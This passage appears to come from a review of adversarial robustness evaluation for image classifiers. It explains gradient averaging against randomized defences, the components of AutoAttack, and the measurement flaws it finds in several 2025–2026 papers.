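Suppose the average gradient in one coordinate is 1, but individual gradients are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient then has the wrong sign 37% of the time, so BIM's steps largely cancel, and 20 of them move the coordinate a net distance of only about five steps in the right direction. If the attacker averages 20 gradients at each point, the standard deviation falls to 3/√20 = 0.67 and the sign is wrong only 7% of the time, but the attack requires 20 times as many gradients.

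Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over a defense's random choices, against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Its designers had tested it only against an attack with one gradient step. After fixing a numerical fault, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. The designers of another defense, random resizing and padding, had considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. Averaging made the attack practical, and the classifier mislabeled every image in all ten runs.

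Random networks also complicate the noise test because they can mislabel an image even without noise. If a network mislabels a clean image in 2% of runs, a tester who classifies 100 noisy copies has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error, even if the noise has no effect. The tester should classify the clean image the same number of times and compare the two error rates. One wrong answer after BIM likewise does not prove that BIM caused the error, so the tester should also classify the attacked image repeatedly.

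Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random choice and attacking the resulting ordinary network. If the attack fails even then, randomness is not what stopped it, and the attack probably contains a mistake. They also warn that attacks without gradients usually do badly on random networks. When these attacks fail, it is therefore poor evidence that the gradients are sound. (Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but its guarantee does not depend on any attack failing.)

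### From BIM to AutoAttack

BIM is still useful as a quick first test, since any error it finds is real. Carlini and colleagues consider it more useful to run either BIM or PGD with a different kind of attack than to run both. Croce and Hein identify two weaknesses that BIM and PGD share: a fixed step size, and a cross-entropy loss whose gradient can round to zero.

AutoAttack, their set of four attacks, addresses both. Its version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole cube. At set intervals, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

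AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD first with cross-entropy and then with a loss based on the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a class score):

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the score of the right class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the earlier picture of a cat, with scores of 5.0, 3.5 and 1.0, the DLR is −1.5/4 = −0.375. Multiplying every score by 10 would not change the network's predictions or the DLR, but it would reduce the cross-entropy from 0.22 to about 0.0000003 and leave almost no gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant of the DLR that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

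The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error, so it builds on its earlier draws, unlike plain noise.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the DLR variant. On another, Square Attack left 20.44%, while the best gradient attack left 32.34% and FAB found no adversarial examples, so no single attack would have been reliable on both networks.

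In one evaluation of networks with random components, each attack step used the average of 20 gradients. One defence had a published accuracy of 40.8% but scored 18.2% in this evaluation, though part of that drop may come from the stronger attacks rather than the averaging.

In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, measured how much each part of AutoAttack contributes. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, three adversarially trained networks and one network with obfuscated gradients. These are the success rates for one of the trained networks and for the obfuscated one, without random starts:

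| Attacks run | Trained network | Queries per image, trained network | Obfuscated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| The above and Auto-PGD with DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| The above and FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| All four, with Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

On the trained network, the last two attacks found nothing new and took almost four fifths of the computation. Results on the other two trained networks were nearly the same. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two versions of Auto-PGD are enough for networks that do not obfuscate gradients. But testers often find out that a network obfuscates gradients only by running an attack like Square Attack. A sensible compromise would be to run it on a sample of the images, then on the rest if it finds errors that Auto-PGD missed.

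They also report that averaging gradients makes little difference. We can learn almost nothing about random networks from this, because turning the averaging on added only about one query per image to the first attack, whereas averaging 20 gradients at every step would have added thousands.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it does not replace an adaptive attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used the leaderboard, which then covered more than 120 defences, to test a method that chooses the combination of attacks automatically.

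### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers still rely on FGSM, noise and a fixed iterative attack, which most now call PGD. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), which uses the name BIM, trains its robust network on BIM examples and reports that network's results only under FGSM and BIM. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a network with the attack it was trained on is likely to overestimate its robustness, and FGSM is too similar to BIM to remove this concern. The results can show that the network learned to resist this family of attacks, but a claim of general robustness would need tests with a different kind of attack.

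*The Shape of Events* (2026) attacks every network it compares using the same PGD settings and cross-entropy loss. It sets the budget in pixel values, before each network rescales them, so the budgets are equal. The attack can still be weaker on some networks than on others, because cross-entropy works badly when a network's scores are very large. The ranking would be more convincing if it stayed the same under the DLR loss. The paper also tests random noise limited to certain spatial frequencies, which is a good way to measure how much the texture of a perturbation matters.

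The size of the noise is harder to interpret in *CCAR* (2026), which uses Gaussian noise, FGSM and 20 steps of PGD. It adds the noise after normalisation, which rescales pixel values before they enter the network. If normalisation divides each value by 0.25, noise with σ = 0.1 is equivalent to noise with σ = 0.025 on the original pixel scale. Readers can use the noise results to compare networks, but they need to convert the units before using the results as a control for the attacks.

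*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) averages accuracy over four attack budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255. An average of 40% could come from accuracies of 80%, 60%, 20% and 0%, or from 40% at every budget, and the second pattern would be a warning sign. The paper also averages results under Gaussian noise with results under blur, compression and other damage, so its summary scores cannot separate fragility from generic sensitivity. It repeats each experiment with five random seeds on seven datasets, which supports its ranking of the networks under these attacks.

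Some papers misdescribe what a test can show. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) calls random Gaussian noise a "basic white box attack", a term for attacks that use full knowledge of the network. Random noise uses no such knowledge, so accuracy under noise is evidence only of average-case robustness. Gradient attacks establish a lower bound on vulnerability, because a better attack could find more errors. Zarras (2025), in *Testing the limits*, compares four gradient attacks on five networks and mistakenly says that such attacks establish an upper bound. The paper also reports that simpler networks sometimes resist better, but the attacks may have suited those networks less well.

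Results are hardest to trust when the defence itself adds noise. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) adds a little Gaussian noise to adversarial images before classifying them, to disrupt the calculated perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that noise corrects many of the errors BIM causes. But an attacker who expects the noise can average gradients over it. Unless the attacks in the paper did this, any gain shows only that noise disrupts images made to fool a network without added noise.

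*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares networks with different kinds of built-in noise. At one attack strength, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for the network without noise and 33% for the best noisy one. Square Attack reduced it to 6% and 75%, respectively. Auto-PGD was stronger than plain PGD, and both were stronger than a single gradient step, so the usual warning signs are absent. But Square Attack is a weak check on random networks, and the gradient attacks would also be weaker if they used only one noisy gradient per step. The 33% is an upper bound on the noisy network's robustness at that strength, and it is likely to be close to the true value only if the attacks averaged their gradients over the noise.
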